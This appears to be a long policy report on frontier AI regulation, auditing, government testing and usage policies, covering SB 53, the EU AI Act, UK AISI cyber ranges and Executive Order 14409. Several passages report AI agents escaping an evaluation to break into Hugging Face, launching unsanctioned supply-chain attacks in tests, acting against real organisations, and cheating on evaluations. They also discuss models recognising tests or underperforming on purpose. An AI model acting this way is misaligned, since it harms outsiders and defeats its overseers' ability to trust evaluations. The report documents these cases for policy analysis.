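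New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act follows much the same pattern from 1 January 2027, with a shorter deadline for reporting incidents and a new oversight office in the state's financial regulator. The EU's AI Act has a lower threshold and a much larger maximum fine.

| | Whom the main duties cover | Central duty | Start | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ calculations and $500 million in revenue | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents within 15 days | 1 January 2026 | $1 million per violation |
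| New York, RAISE Act | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Publish a framework and follow it; report incidents within 72 hours | 1 January 2027 | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| EU, AI Act | Providers of models with "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ calculations | Evaluate models, reduce serious risks, report incidents, secure the model | Duties from 2 August 2025; enforcement from 2 August 2026 | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

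Illinois went further than California on auditing with SB 315, which requires annual independent audits from 2028. In California, a developer must describe how it uses outside assessors, but one that makes very little use of them might comply by saying so.

Two California acts of 2026 deal with AI auditors. SB 813 began in 2025 as a proposal for state-approved private bodies to certify developers, who would get some protection in court in return. AB 1405 began as a proposal for a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct. A register gives the state a list of who is doing the work and a place to record complaints, but it does not ensure that the auditors are competent.

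Only California's attorney general can seek penalties under SB 53, the state's transparency law, so private plaintiffs have to sue under other laws. Duball describes a class action brought against OpenAI under the state's computer-crime statute over the Hugging Face break-in. The plaintiffs also cite SB 53 to argue that OpenAI cannot excuse itself by saying that its agents acted on their own, so the law may influence the case even though they cannot sue under it.

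SB 53 and the RAISE Act mostly enforce whatever the company has written. Suppose one developer promises to halt training if its model reaches a certain hacking ability, and another promises only to consider whether further measures are appropriate. If both models reach that ability and both developers carry on training, only the first has broken the law, although the danger is the same. Such laws make precise promises legally riskier than vague ones, so Google DeepMind's practice of writing that measures "may" change if necessary looks legally prudent.

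A company can also change its rules. California requires a developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but does not require the new version to be as strict as the old one. A company can leave some of its promises out of the document that the law enforces. Anthropic wrote a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. The promises that attracted the most attention, including the pledge to pause that Anthropic dropped in February 2026, were in the voluntary policy.

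Ambiguous wording can make a company's rules hard to enforce even when the company doesn't change them. It is unclear whether OpenAI kept its rule in the case of Astra. If that rule is also in the framework OpenAI follows under SB 53, a prosecutor would have to show that the company's August security requirements did not meet it, and OpenAI would have a reasonable defence.

Still, this approach has advantages over a purely voluntary one. A large developer can no longer legally go without a framework, publish one and ignore it, or lie about whether it has complied. Legislators who know little about AI also avoid writing into law a technical standard that may be wrong within a year. But they give up control over how strict the rules are. And with maximum penalties of $1 million to $3 million per violation, a very large company might decide that breaking a rule is worth the fine.

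### The EU sets part of the standard itself

The EU's AI Act comes closer to setting the standard itself. Providers of the most capable general-purpose models must evaluate them, including through adversarial testing, and must assess and reduce "systemic risks", roughly those large enough to affect the whole EU market. They must also report serious incidents and protect the models against theft. These duties apply to any provider that puts such a model on the EU market, including American and Chinese companies, even if the model's weights are public.

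A Code of Practice, published in July 2025, sets out the details. Signing is voluntary. A company can show that it complies with the Act by following the Code; otherwise it must show this another way. The Code's safety chapter requires every signatory to examine four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; cyberattacks; loss of human control; and harmful manipulation. It also calls for independent outside evaluation, with some exceptions. A company whose framework left out cyberattacks would not comply with the Code, even if it followed that framework.

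Even the Code leaves the hardest decision, how much risk is acceptable, to the company, which must justify its choice. Europe therefore specifies which risks a company must examine and broadly how, but not exactly when it must stop. Unlike in California, a public authority in Europe can reject the company's choice.

Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission has been able to demand documents from AI providers. If these are not enough to judge whether a provider complies, it can evaluate the model itself or appoint independent experts. It can require access through the provider's usual interface or by further technical means, including access to the source code. If it finds a serious risk, it can require the provider to reduce the risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that refuses access can be fined as if it had broken one of its main duties. For a company with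 worldwide sales of €50 billion, the maximum fine would be €1.5 billion.

Under the Act, the Commission may also enter into a dialogue with a provider before requiring a measure. If the provider offers commitments to reduce a systemic risk, the Commission can make them binding by a formal decision. The provider could then no longer rewrite them on its own, as it can with a framework under SB 53.

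Providers of models that were on the market before 2 August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply with the EU rules. The duties apply to models that a company puts on the EU market, so they may not cover a model that it uses only inside an American laboratory. A recall cannot retrieve weights that people have already downloaded. The Commission has had these powers for only a few months, so companies do not yet know how readily it will use them against an American developer or how the US government would respond.

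### Broken promises as deception

The United States has no comparable federal law for AI, but an old law, Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act, forbids unfair or deceptive business practices. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) treats a statement as deceptive if it is likely to mislead reasonable consumers about something that matters to their decisions. These consumers can include businesses, and the FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive them.

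The FTC has long applied its ban on deceptive practices to privacy policies. No general federal law required companies to publish these policies, but if a company told customers it would not share their data and then shared it, the statement could be deceptive. The same reasoning could apply to a safety framework. If a developer told customers that it monitored all its agents but did not, or promised evaluation results with every release and then left them out, the FTC could argue that it had misled those customers.

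An FTC case over a safety framework would be harder to prove than most privacy cases. Customers care directly about their own data, but the FTC would have to show that they also cared about something like a threshold for biological weapons when they chose a model. A hospital or bank buying an AI agent might well care about security promises. The law also distinguishes a false statement from a change of mind. Anthropic was open about dropping its pledge to pause, which makes deception difficult to argue. A company that quietly stopped following its policy while leaving it on its website would have a much harder time defending itself.

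The FTC generally cannot fine a company for a first deceptive practice under Section 5. It usually obtains an order or settlement that sets requirements for the company, often for 20 years, and can include regular outside assessments. A company that breaks the order can face large fines, such as the $5 billion that Facebook agreed to pay in 2019. A voluntary promise can therefore become enforceable, but only after the company has broken it and the FTC has acted.

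An FTC official confirmed to Reuters on 30 September 2026 that the agency was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI developers. It is hard to predict how far the investigation will go. On 29 September, Trump listed the agencies that would deal with people who misuse AI and, as Duball notes, left out the FTC. Days later he put the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, on the Super Intelligence Force, whose tasks include managing the government's relations with AI companies. Ferguson therefore helps manage a cooperative relationship with companies that his agency is investigating.

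### The argument over private auditors

Governments that doubt they can check companies' promises themselves can license private bodies to do it. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) proposes that the government authorise and oversee several such bodies. A developer could choose to join one, which would set requirements and certify that the developer met a heightened standard of care. In return, the developer would gain protection from lawsuits over harm caused by customers who misuse its models.

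Ball's main argument is that a conventional regulator probably couldn't adapt quickly enough, since developers change their models almost weekly and their training methods every few years. Several laws applied only to models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Developers then found that extra training at the end could greatly improve models, and Ball says many of those thresholds would have missed the resulting "reasoning" models. He would rather regulate the company as a whole, including its internal models and research practices. That looks like good advice after the summer of 2026, when OpenAI's worst failures took place in its own research and test systems.

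He also thinks that nobody yet knows the best way to govern frontier AI, so several bodies should try different methods and compete on cost, standards and ways of checking compliance. An intermediary could also pass safety information between rival companies, which might hesitate to share it directly for fear of breaking competition law. And a private body can offer salaries closer to those at AI companies, which are trying to hire the same few people who can judge a frontier model.

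An auditor chosen and paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient, because a strict auditor loses the client. If several auditors compete, developers can choose the most lenient. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) provides good evidence of this problem from pollution audits in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory hired its own auditor. Auditors routinely reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true figure was higher.

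The researchers in the same study then changed the rules for a randomly chosen group of factories. They assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sent other people to repeat some of the measurements. The auditors became much more truthful, and the factories reduced their pollution. This suggests that the problem comes more from letting companies choose and pay their own auditors than from private auditing itself.

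The remedy is harder to apply to frontier AI than to factory emissions. A second inspector can measure the same chimney, but two competent evaluators may disagree in good faith about whether a model has crossed a threshold. Repeat checks would work better on plain facts, such as whether the weights were encrypted or how quickly staff responded to an alarm. Random assignment also requires enough qualified auditors with no ties to the companies, and the field is still small. SaferAI, for instance, graded a framework that it had helped to write.

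Ball's plan relies partly on government oversight to prevent a race to the bottom, along with other safeguards. A private body has a reason to be strict if the government can withdraw its licence. But officials have to recognise a poor audit before they can punish it, which takes some of the expertise that private bodies were supposed to supply. A licensing scheme would therefore still need a competent public agency, though perhaps a smaller one than a regulator that did all the audits itself.

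Reputation also restrains auditors. METR and Redwood reviewed OpenAI's systems at its invitation and still published serious criticisms. Both organisations depend on being known for candour, and a flattering report could have harmed them more than OpenAI's displeasure. This is encouraging, but the evidence comes from a voluntary pilot with two research organisations. A large commercial firm that earned most of its income from a few AI developers would face a stronger temptation to soften its findings.

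Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, told AP that the "only way" to reduce AI's harms is through strong legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between companies. If he is right about liability, Ball's scheme gives up one of the few existing pressures on developers by protecting them from lawsuits. That pressure appears to be real, since Anthropic has warned prospective shareholders of "significant and unpredictable legal claims", according to Duball. The unpredictability is also why developers might accept strict certification in exchange for protection.

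Ball's bargain covers only misuse by customers. OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, so certification would not have protected OpenAI from the lawsuit it now faces. This limit makes the bargain easier to defend, provided that audits are strict enough to replace the lawsuits that victims of misuse could no longer win.

Under the accord, each company hires its own auditor, the same arrangement that failed in Gujarat. The six signatories could fix much of this problem without a new law by paying into a common fund and letting someone else assign the auditors.

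## Government testing: access, findings and powers

Government evaluators are not paid by the companies they examine, so they avoid the conflict of interest that Gujarat's pollution auditors had. But in the United States and Britain, the developer decides whether the government's testing body may see an unreleased model, and which version it sees. Neither country's testing body can stop a release.

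### From the agreement to the report

Government evaluations begin with an agreement with the developer. On 5 May 2026, CAISI added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to its partners and said it had renegotiated its 2024 agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI to match the Trump administration's priorities, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. The five agreements provide for joint research and for testing before and after release. Meta was not among the five developers, although it later signed the White House accord. UK AISI has similar voluntary agreements, including one with Microsoft that it also announced on 5 May.

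The developer then supplies a model, often a checkpoint (a copy saved partway through development), and may continue training afterward. For CAISI's more than 40 evaluations, companies frequently weakened or removed the safeguards first, because a model that refuses to write an attack program may still be able to write one.

According to NIST, specialists from other parts of the government can join CAISI's tests through the TRAINS Taskforce, and the agreements allow testing in classified settings. Private auditors would find this hard to match. A nuclear weapons expert, for example, can't ask a model the most revealing questions on an ordinary network, because the questions themselves may be classified.

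The simplest tests are lists of questions with known answers. Others give the model a computer and a task. UK AISI has tested models' hacking ability since 2023, at first through conversation and later with "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which a model must break into a system to retrieve hidden text. It now has 95 of these challenges at four levels of difficulty, according to Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*. It has also built cyber ranges, which are simulated networks where an attack takes many steps.

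After a test, evaluators have to read what the model did as well as check the result. In the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026), computer scientist Sayash Kapoor gives the example of an agent that books a flight. An evaluator who checks only the booking will miss a serious mistake the agent made on the way. In hacking tests, a model can also reach the right result by a route the testers didn't intend. The AI Security Institute found cheating of some kind in all its cyber capability evaluations, and it has released software to help evaluators follow an agent's work through long transcripts.

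The evaluators report to the developer, which decides what to change. CAISI describes its agreements as a way to drive voluntary improvements to products. The public learns much less than the developer does. UK AISI publishes articles about many of the models it tests, usually with scores and some description of the method. CAISI used to publish reports on some models, but by August 2026 it had stopped, and members of Congress were asking why.

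### A simulated attack, ten times over

UK AISI's best-known range, "The Last Ones", simulates an attack on a company's network in 32 steps, from first exploring the network to taking it over completely. The institute estimates the whole attack would take a human expert 20 hours. Each attempt can use up to 100 million tokens, the short pieces of text that a model processes and generates.

Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to complete all 32 steps. It did so in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to the AI Security Institute's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, published in April 2026. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. In May, the institute's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* covered a newer checkpoint of Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5.

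| Model | Range | Attempts completed | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, April | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | The Last Ones | 6 of 10 | 26% to 88% |
| GPT-5.5, May | The Last Ones | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint, May | Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 | 7% to 65% |

The last column is calculated from the counts by a standard formula, not taken from the institute, and assumes that each attempt is independent and has the same chance of success. A 95% confidence interval comes from a method that captures the true success rate at least 95% of the time. The April model succeeded three times in ten. If its true rate were 7%, it would have only about a 2.5% chance of doing that well or better, and if its true rate were 65%, it would have only about a 2.5% chance of doing that badly or worse. Ten attempts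 are therefore too few to show whether the model succeeds one time in fifteen or two times in three.

The newer checkpoint's 6 successes in 10 attempts, against the older one's 3 in 10, are also weaker evidence of improvement than they look. If the nine successes fell at random between the two sets of ten attempts, a gap of three or more would appear 37% of the time. These scores alone do not show that the newer checkpoint is better, but it probably is, because it also completed a second range that the older one had failed. To estimate a success rate near 30% to within ten percentage points, the institute would need about 80 attempts.

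A difference of one success in GPT-5.5's score should matter little. Digital Watch, summarising an earlier UK AISI report, gave the model two completed attempts out of ten, while the May article gave it three. Both figures are consistent with almost the same range of true success rates.

For some decisions, though, the exact success rate hardly matters. A government deciding whether to warn hospitals and banks needs to see only one genuine success, because an attacker can try again. Even a model that succeeds in 7% of attempts would have about a 50% chance of getting through at least once in ten, provided the failures did not alert anyone.

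### Why a success tells more than a failure

A model that completes an attack under fair conditions has the ability to do so, at least under those conditions. A failure is harder to interpret, because the model may lack the skill or the testers may have given it too little time, poor tools or clumsy instructions.

Cooling Tower, UK AISI's second range, simulates an attack on operational technology, the computers that run physical equipment such as a power plant. Mythos Preview could not complete it in April. The institute warned that this did not show the model was bad at attacking industrial systems, because it had got stuck in the office part of the network and had never been properly tested on the industrial part. A month later, the newer checkpoint completed the range in three of ten attempts. Even ten failures in ten attempts would be compatible with a true success rate as high as 31%.

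A model's score also depends on how much computing the tester allows. On The Last Ones, models were still making progress at the limit of 100 million tokens, and UK AISI expects they would do better with more. A criminal group or a foreign intelligence service may be willing to pay for more. For its shorter tasks, the institute allows only 2.5 million tokens so that it can compare models over time, and it acknowledges that this understates what they can do.

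Some tests have become too easy. In February 2026, UK AISI estimated that the length of cyber task a model could complete with 80% reliability, measured by how long a human expert would need, had doubled every 4.7 months since late 2024. Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then both beat that trend by an unknown amount. Only six of the tasks take a human eight hours or longer, and Mythos Preview completed all six every time, even with the limited budget, so its results give only a minimum estimate of its ability.

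A model might also underperform on purpose, or behave differently because it recognises a test. In one UK AISI experiment, an agent in a supposedly sealed test environment worked out the institute's name, the identity of one of its operators and a timeline of some of its research. The agent was not hiding anything, but an agent that can learn this much could probably tell an evaluation from ordinary work, which weakens conclusions based on good behaviour in the evaluation.

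Successful test results also need careful interpretation. The Last Ones has no defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, and the model starts with access to the network. UK AISI therefore concluded only that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended systems once it had network access. UK AISI is now building ranges with active defences. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research told NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is "very difficult" to make results meaningful outside the settings tested. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford, told NPR that the problem grows as evaluators move from single models to groups of agents, because more things can vary between runs.

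### Two tests that disagree about Astra

Testing a model's capabilities is easier than testing what it will do unprompted. On 28 September 2026, UK AISI reported that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations more often than earlier OpenAI models. In a supply-chain attack, the attacker tampers with software that the target will later install. According to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (2026), a pre-release version of Astra completed such an attack, on targets outside its assignment, in 29.2% of runs, compared with 6.3% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's cyber filters were off.

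OpenAI's own test, modelled on the Hugging Face break-in, had instead favoured Astra. GPT-5.6 Sol tried to cheat by attacking the surrounding infrastructure in more than half of the tests, and Astra never did. Both results can be right, since the two tests gave the models different incentives. But anyone who had seen only OpenAI's figure would have concluded that Astra was much less inclined than Sol to attack things it shouldn't, when UK AISI's figure suggested the opposite.

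One possible explanation is that OpenAI's test resembled something the model had met in training. On 9 September, OpenAI amended Astra's system card to clarify which evaluations it had built after training, and how the test based on the Hugging Face break-in related to that training. A model trained out of one kind of misbehaviour will tend to do well on tests of that kind but may do no better elsewhere. This is a strong practical argument for government testing, because an outside body that designs its own scenarios and keeps them out of the developer's training data can find failures that the developer's tests no longer detect.

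The timing was less useful. UK AISI published its finding 25 days after OpenAI had begun to release Astra.

Government testing can also put outsiders at risk. UK AISI reported that in 2026 it tested seven models on two cyber ranges, and that in ten of the 122 runs, agents took action against real people or organisations online. Anthropic's Mythos 5 attempted an unsanctioned supply-chain attack. UK AISI's mistake was similar to one OpenAI had made in July, when OpenAI's agents escaped an internal evaluation and got into Hugging Face. UK AISI disclosed its own incident, investigated it and tightened the security of its test systems, though it said in October that some of that work remained.

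### What follows from a result

When a model does badly on a test, the evaluators usually tell the developer, which may then strengthen a filter, retrain the model or limit who can use it. If the developer does nothing, CAISI and UK AISI cannot penalize it.

Test results can still be valuable to people outside the company. After testing Mythos Preview, UK AISI advised organisations to install security updates, control access to their systems and keep thorough logs, and it directed them to a government scheme that helps with these measures. The advice applies to attacks using any model, including models from developers that have never dealt with UK AISI. Governments can also test open-weight models, which anyone can download, without asking permission. In July 2026, UK AISI and CAISI jointly assessed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model, and found that it was worse at hacking than the leading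 American closed models. As with GLM-5.2, the finding came too late to affect the release.

The consequences are more serious when a body with legal powers acts. The European Commission can order a provider to restrict or withdraw a model. In the United States, the Commerce Department used export controls in June 2026 to take two Anthropic models off the market temporarily. The testing bodies do not have these powers themselves, and no published rule ties the use of the powers to a particular test score.

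### The June order and the framework nobody outside has read

Executive Order 14409, which President Trump signed on 2 June 2026, gave the government a more formal role in the process. It provides for 30 days of government access before a covered frontier model goes to trusted partners. It also lets a developer ask whether a model still in development is covered, and work with officials to choose the partners. The Federal Register text calls for protections for confidentiality, cybersecurity and intellectual property, and against misconduct by insiders.

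Much of the order is about helping defenders. It directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse where companies and agencies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of fixes, and it suggests giving covered models to organisations such as rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. The plan seems to be for defenders to use a new model to find and repair weaknesses before attackers have anything as good, so the 30 days would serve a purpose even if no official objected to a release.

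Stanciuc (2026) reports in *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* that the tests cover only hacking ability. A model that was poor at hacking but could help a novice make a biological weapon would not meet the definition of a covered model, and its developer would have no obligations under the framework. CAISI's separate agreements could cover the model if its developer had signed one. The Congressional Research Service says the framework could also miss dangers if major developers stay out, if officials define covered models narrowly, or if the review is too short.

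The order does not authorize compulsory licensing, so nobody can use it to block a release. However, section 5 preserves any powers agencies already have to intervene under other laws, including the export controls that the Commerce Department used against Anthropic's models.

Officials discussed the finished framework with companies on 4 August. Meta, Nvidia, Microsoft, OpenAI, Anthropic and some smaller firms attended, according to Forlini's *‘Baffling’: White House won’t publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (2026). Three people familiar with the discussions told Axios that only participating companies would get the details (*White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps*, 2026). In September, CBS News reported that the framework did not oblige the government to release results or say which companies had taken part. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company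 had submitted Astra.

The order makes the benchmark classified, and there is a reasonable case for that. A published list of hacking tests would help developers train for them, and a precise threshold might show an adversary what American agencies consider dangerous. Neither reason applies to the review procedure. Officials could say who reviews a model, how long the review takes, what a developer may do if it disagrees and how many models have been reviewed, without revealing anything useful to a hacker.

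According to Forlini, Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations wrote that "secret, voluntary rules" could not regulate such an important technology. Stan (2026), in *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage*, is concerned that mostly large companies have read the rules, while officials largely left open-source developers out of the preview. A small developer that expects to reach the threshold next year cannot plan for a process it has not seen. A coalition of groups from the left and right has called for the rules to be published.

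The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) objects that the order has the director of the NSA both set the threshold and decide which models meet it, so no outsider can catch an error. The order also gives no criteria for choosing trusted partners, although early access to the best hacking model is commercially valuable. The federation proposes that federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, check the evaluation standards, and that NIST publish criteria for choosing partners. The research centres already have secure facilities, and their contracts restrict outside work, so they do not take money from AI developers. The federation accepts that adding an assessor would take more time.

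### A small centre with no permanent head

The NSA and CAISSI now share responsibility for American testing, but CAISSI is struggling. The Associated Press reported on 8 November 2026 that the centre receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. The administration hired a director in April and dismissed him within days. His replacement resigned after a few months, and the head of NIST has been standing in since. The centre had also stopped publishing its research. OpenAI was among those asking the government to give the centre more money and support, an unusual request from a company the centre tests.

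Two former officials, speaking anonymously, told the Associated Press that staff at the centre had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear political appointees could soften or suppress findings that embarrass the technology industry, which the administration has chosen to let police itself. Others think closeness to the president could bring the centre more attention and perhaps more money. The White House did not respond to specific questions about the centre.

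Both readings could be right. A centre with $10 million and no permanent director could benefit from a powerful patron, and that patron could also ask it to keep quiet. The new arrangement probably doesn't explain the lack of publications, because Congress was already asking about that in August, before the reporting change. But the lack of publications makes the arrangement harder to judge. Unless CAISSI regularly publishes its results, outsiders can't check whether it still reports bad news about companies the White House favours.

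Logan Koepke of the nonprofit Upturn asked in the same article what government evaluators are for if companies are also hiring their own. The best answers are probably that government evaluators have access to secret information and don't depend on developers for money. CAISI has such access through its links to other agencies. Its independence from developers is worth less if it isn't also independent of politicians who have their own reasons to please developers.

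### What a compulsory review would have to settle

Requiring developers to submit their models for government testing would close the most obvious gap, but it would not settle who does the testing, whether anyone can stop a release, or what happens if the testing is late.

OpenAI published a proposal for federal legislation in June 2026. According to the Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), Congress would write recent and pending state laws, including those of California, New York and Illinois, into federal law and prevent states from making their own. The proposal would also strengthen CAISI as the government's main evaluator and ask it to measure how far AI systems are improving themselves. None of the duties in those state laws allows an official to hold back a model before release, so copying them into federal law would not create that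 power.

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in September 2025, would have the Department of Energy run a testing programme. Developers of the most advanced systems could not deploy them unless they took part and gave the department what it asked for. A developer that deployed a system anyway would face a fine of at least $1 million a day. As introduced, the bill requires developers to cooperate with testing but does not require their models to pass.

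| | Who tests | Who may stop a release | If the tester runs late |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14409 | NSA and other agencies | Nobody, under the order itself | The developer may go ahead |
| OpenAI's proposal of June 2026 | A stronger CAISI | Nobody, under the state laws it would copy | Those laws set no waiting period |
| Risk Evaluation Act, as introduced | Department of Energy | The ban applies if the developer does not cooperate | Apparently no bar, if the developer has cooperated |

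Lawmakers who want the government to have a real power to block a release would have to decide whether a company may go ahead if the government has not responded. American drug law uses both defaults. A company that wants to begin testing a new drug on people notifies the Food and Drug Administration and may start after 30 days unless the agency objects. To sell the drug, it must wait for the agency's approval, however long that takes.

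If developers can release a model once the review period ends, an overworked agency lets dangerous models through because it hasn't finished examining them. If release requires approval, the agency holds up harmless models for the same reason. The choice matters most when the tester is short of staff, as CAISSI clearly is on the Associated Press's figures. On a budget of $10 million, requiring approval could amount to an unannounced moratorium, while allowing release at the deadline could amount to no review at all. A compromise would be to allow release after a fixed period, but let the agency extend it once if early tests showed a specific danger and it gave its reasons in writing.

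### Delay, leaks and political pressure

The administration's main objection to compulsory review is delay. CBS News reports that Trump worries about slowing innovation. Thirty days is a long time for a company whose rivals release new models every few weeks. Delay also affects security, because software flaws stay open longer if defenders have to wait for a model that finds them. Under the June order, even the trusted partners wait until the government's period is over.

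Much of this delay is avoidable, because government tests can run alongside the company's own. OpenAI began releasing Astra 27 days after its first warning about the model, a gap nearly as long as the order's window. Evaluators can also save time by repeating only the tests whose results are still uncertain, and UK AISI has released a tool for this. But a review that ends before the evaluators have given the model enough attempts and computing power will tend to miss abilities, and the developer may then cite the result as reassurance.

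Leaks are a more awkward problem, because the version of a model that is most useful to evaluators is also the most useful to a thief. The Congressional Research Service warns that sensitive details about models, gathered in federal systems, would attract attackers. An evaluator that works over a secure connection to the developer's servers doesn't need to hold the weights, so the worst leak, theft of the weights, can't happen at its end. Its reports on how to defeat a safeguard would still be worth stealing. UK AISI's incident suggests that evaluators also have to protect outsiders from the model they are testing.

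A government might go easy on a company it likes or needs, or use a safety review to punish one it is quarrelling with. The second danger is plausible. In March 2026 the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to loosen its limits on autonomous weapons, as Tom's Hardware reports, and a judge later called the move "Orwellian". A biased finding does limited damage while the testers can only advise. If they could forbid a release, a company would need to know the criteria in advance, see the reasons for a refusal and be able to challenge them in court. Otherwise, outsiders couldn't tell whether the government had refused because of the model's hacking ability or the company's politics.

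## User agreements: usage policies, vetted access and their enforcement

Since officials in the United States and Britain usually cannot stop a release, much of the control over how a model is used afterwards comes from the developer's contract with its customers. The model stays on the developer's servers, so the developer can enforce the contract without first going to court.

The usage policy is normally a separate document that the contract makes binding by referring to it. Anthropic's consumer terms, for instance, allow people to use its services only if they comply with its usage policy and list of supported countries. An Anthropic contract for schools includes the same documents and requires the customer to cooperate with reasonable requests for information. When a business builds Claude into its own product, Anthropic applies the policy to the product's users as well, and the business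 must make sure those users comply or risk losing its own access.

### What three providers forbid

OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026) took effect on 20 November. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* took effect on 12 November, according to ConductAtlas, a service that tracks changes in companies' terms. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) is older and much shorter.

| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
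|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons | No development, purchase or use, including conventional weapons | No design, production, testing or targeting; no arming of drones | No separate clause; bans on illegal activity, violence and terrorism |
| Cyberattack | No breach of or damage to other people's systems | No hacking without the owner's permission; authorised research allowed | No malware, phishing or disruption of services |
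| Surveillance | No real-time biometric identification in public; police and intelligence uses need approval | No tracking without consent, predictive policing or advice on whom to arrest | No tracking or monitoring without consent |
| Customer's owners | No rule in the usage policy | No companies controlled from unsupported countries | No rule in the use policy |
| Training other models | No use of outputs to build substitutes for OpenAI's models | No use of outputs to train any AI model without permission | No use of the Gemini API to build competing models |

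The policies differ most on weapons. Anthropic's lists specific prohibited changes to a pathogen, such as making it spread more easily or resist treatment. Google's general bans would cover someone building a bomb but might not cover a licensed manufacturer designing a lawful rifle. Vague wording in a safety framework makes it harder to hold a company to its commitments, but in a usage policy it leaves the company free to act, because the company enforces the rules. The detail in Anthropic's policy mainly helps customers know what is prohibited, and even then Anthropic may suspend an account on suspicion.

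Whether a hacking request is acceptable depends on whether the target's owner has given permission. A bank testing its own network and a criminal trying to rob the bank could send the same request, and the provider usually cannot tell who owns the target.

OpenAI also forbids "unsolicited safety testing", and Anthropic forbids unauthorised attempts to bypass its safeguards. The obvious reason is that any attacker could claim to be a researcher. But an independent researcher who looks for failures without asking first may lose the account, so outside checks on a closed model again depend on the developer's consent.

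Providers also choose where they sell. Google's *Gemini API Additional Terms of Service* allow developers to use its models only in listed regions. According to the Irish broadcaster RTÉ, neither ChatGPT nor Claude is available in China, although some people there reach them through VPNs, which disguise a user's location. In *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), Anthropic reported that companies from restricted countries were also getting access through subsidiaries incorporated elsewhere.

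Anthropic barred any organisation controlled from a restricted country, wherever it operates. This includes any organisation more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in such a country. A Singapore firm that is 60% owned by a company in Beijing is barred. One with a 40% Chinese stake is not automatically barred, though the broader wording about control might still cover it. The Decoder's *Anthropic bans companies majority controlled by China, Russia, Iran and North Korea* calls this the first such change by a major American AI company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic blocks Chinese-controlled firms from Claude AI* puts the lost revenue in the "low hundreds of millions of dollars".

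One of Anthropic's reasons was distillation, in which a developer trains its own model on the answers of a better one. This can be far cheaper than developing the same abilities from scratch. OpenAI's November policy bars distillation, including using its models to write training tasks for a rival model, grade the rival's answers or select its training data, even if somebody else does the training. OpenAI cites the safety risk that distillation can transfer a model's abilities without its safeguards.

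### From a suspicious request to a closed account

Enforcement starts before the first request, when the provider checks a payment method and perhaps a location or identity. These checks are often weak. In June 2026, when the Commerce Department barred foreigners from using two of Anthropic's models, the company could not distinguish American users from others and had to switch the models off for everyone, according to an article on Mondaq. Anthropic has since changed its privacy policy to let it collect citizenship data.

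Once a customer is using the model, filters check requests and answers and block some of them immediately. A block does not prove wrongdoing, as Anthropic's policy acknowledges. Other software looks for patterns over time. According to Google's *Abuse monitoring*, automated systems scan the use of its Gemini models, and projects with persistent suspicious activity go to manual review.

The response to a violation depends on the provider and the offence. Anthropic may warn a customer, slow or limit their access, suspend it or close the account. According to Google's *Generative AI Prohibited Use Policy*, Google notifies the user of a confirmed violation, and repeated violations can lead to restrictions on their whole Google account. This is a heavier penalty than losing access to a chatbot for anyone who uses that account for email. Both Google and OpenAI let users appeal.

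OpenAI and Anthropic promise in their policies to report child sexual abuse material, and American law requires OpenAI to do so. Neither policy makes the same promise about a planned attack on a power station, for example, so whether the authorities hear of one depends largely on the company's judgement.

Lawsuits are a slow last resort, but companies can use them against people who never accepted a user agreement. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group it accused of using stolen customer credentials to access OpenAI's models on Microsoft's cloud service and selling that access to others. A court let Microsoft seize a website the group relied on, and in February 2025 the company named four defendants, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam. Microsoft brought the case under computer-crime and other statutes because the defendants were not its customers.

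Most of this enforcement takes place after the customer has access. Until 9 November 2022, OpenAI required developers to register their applications in some form. It then switched to monitoring for violations, three weeks before it released ChatGPT. Approving each use in advance would hardly have been practical for a service with hundreds of millions of users, but providers have returned to advance approval for the most dangerous abilities.

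### Glasswing: access by invitation, then by application

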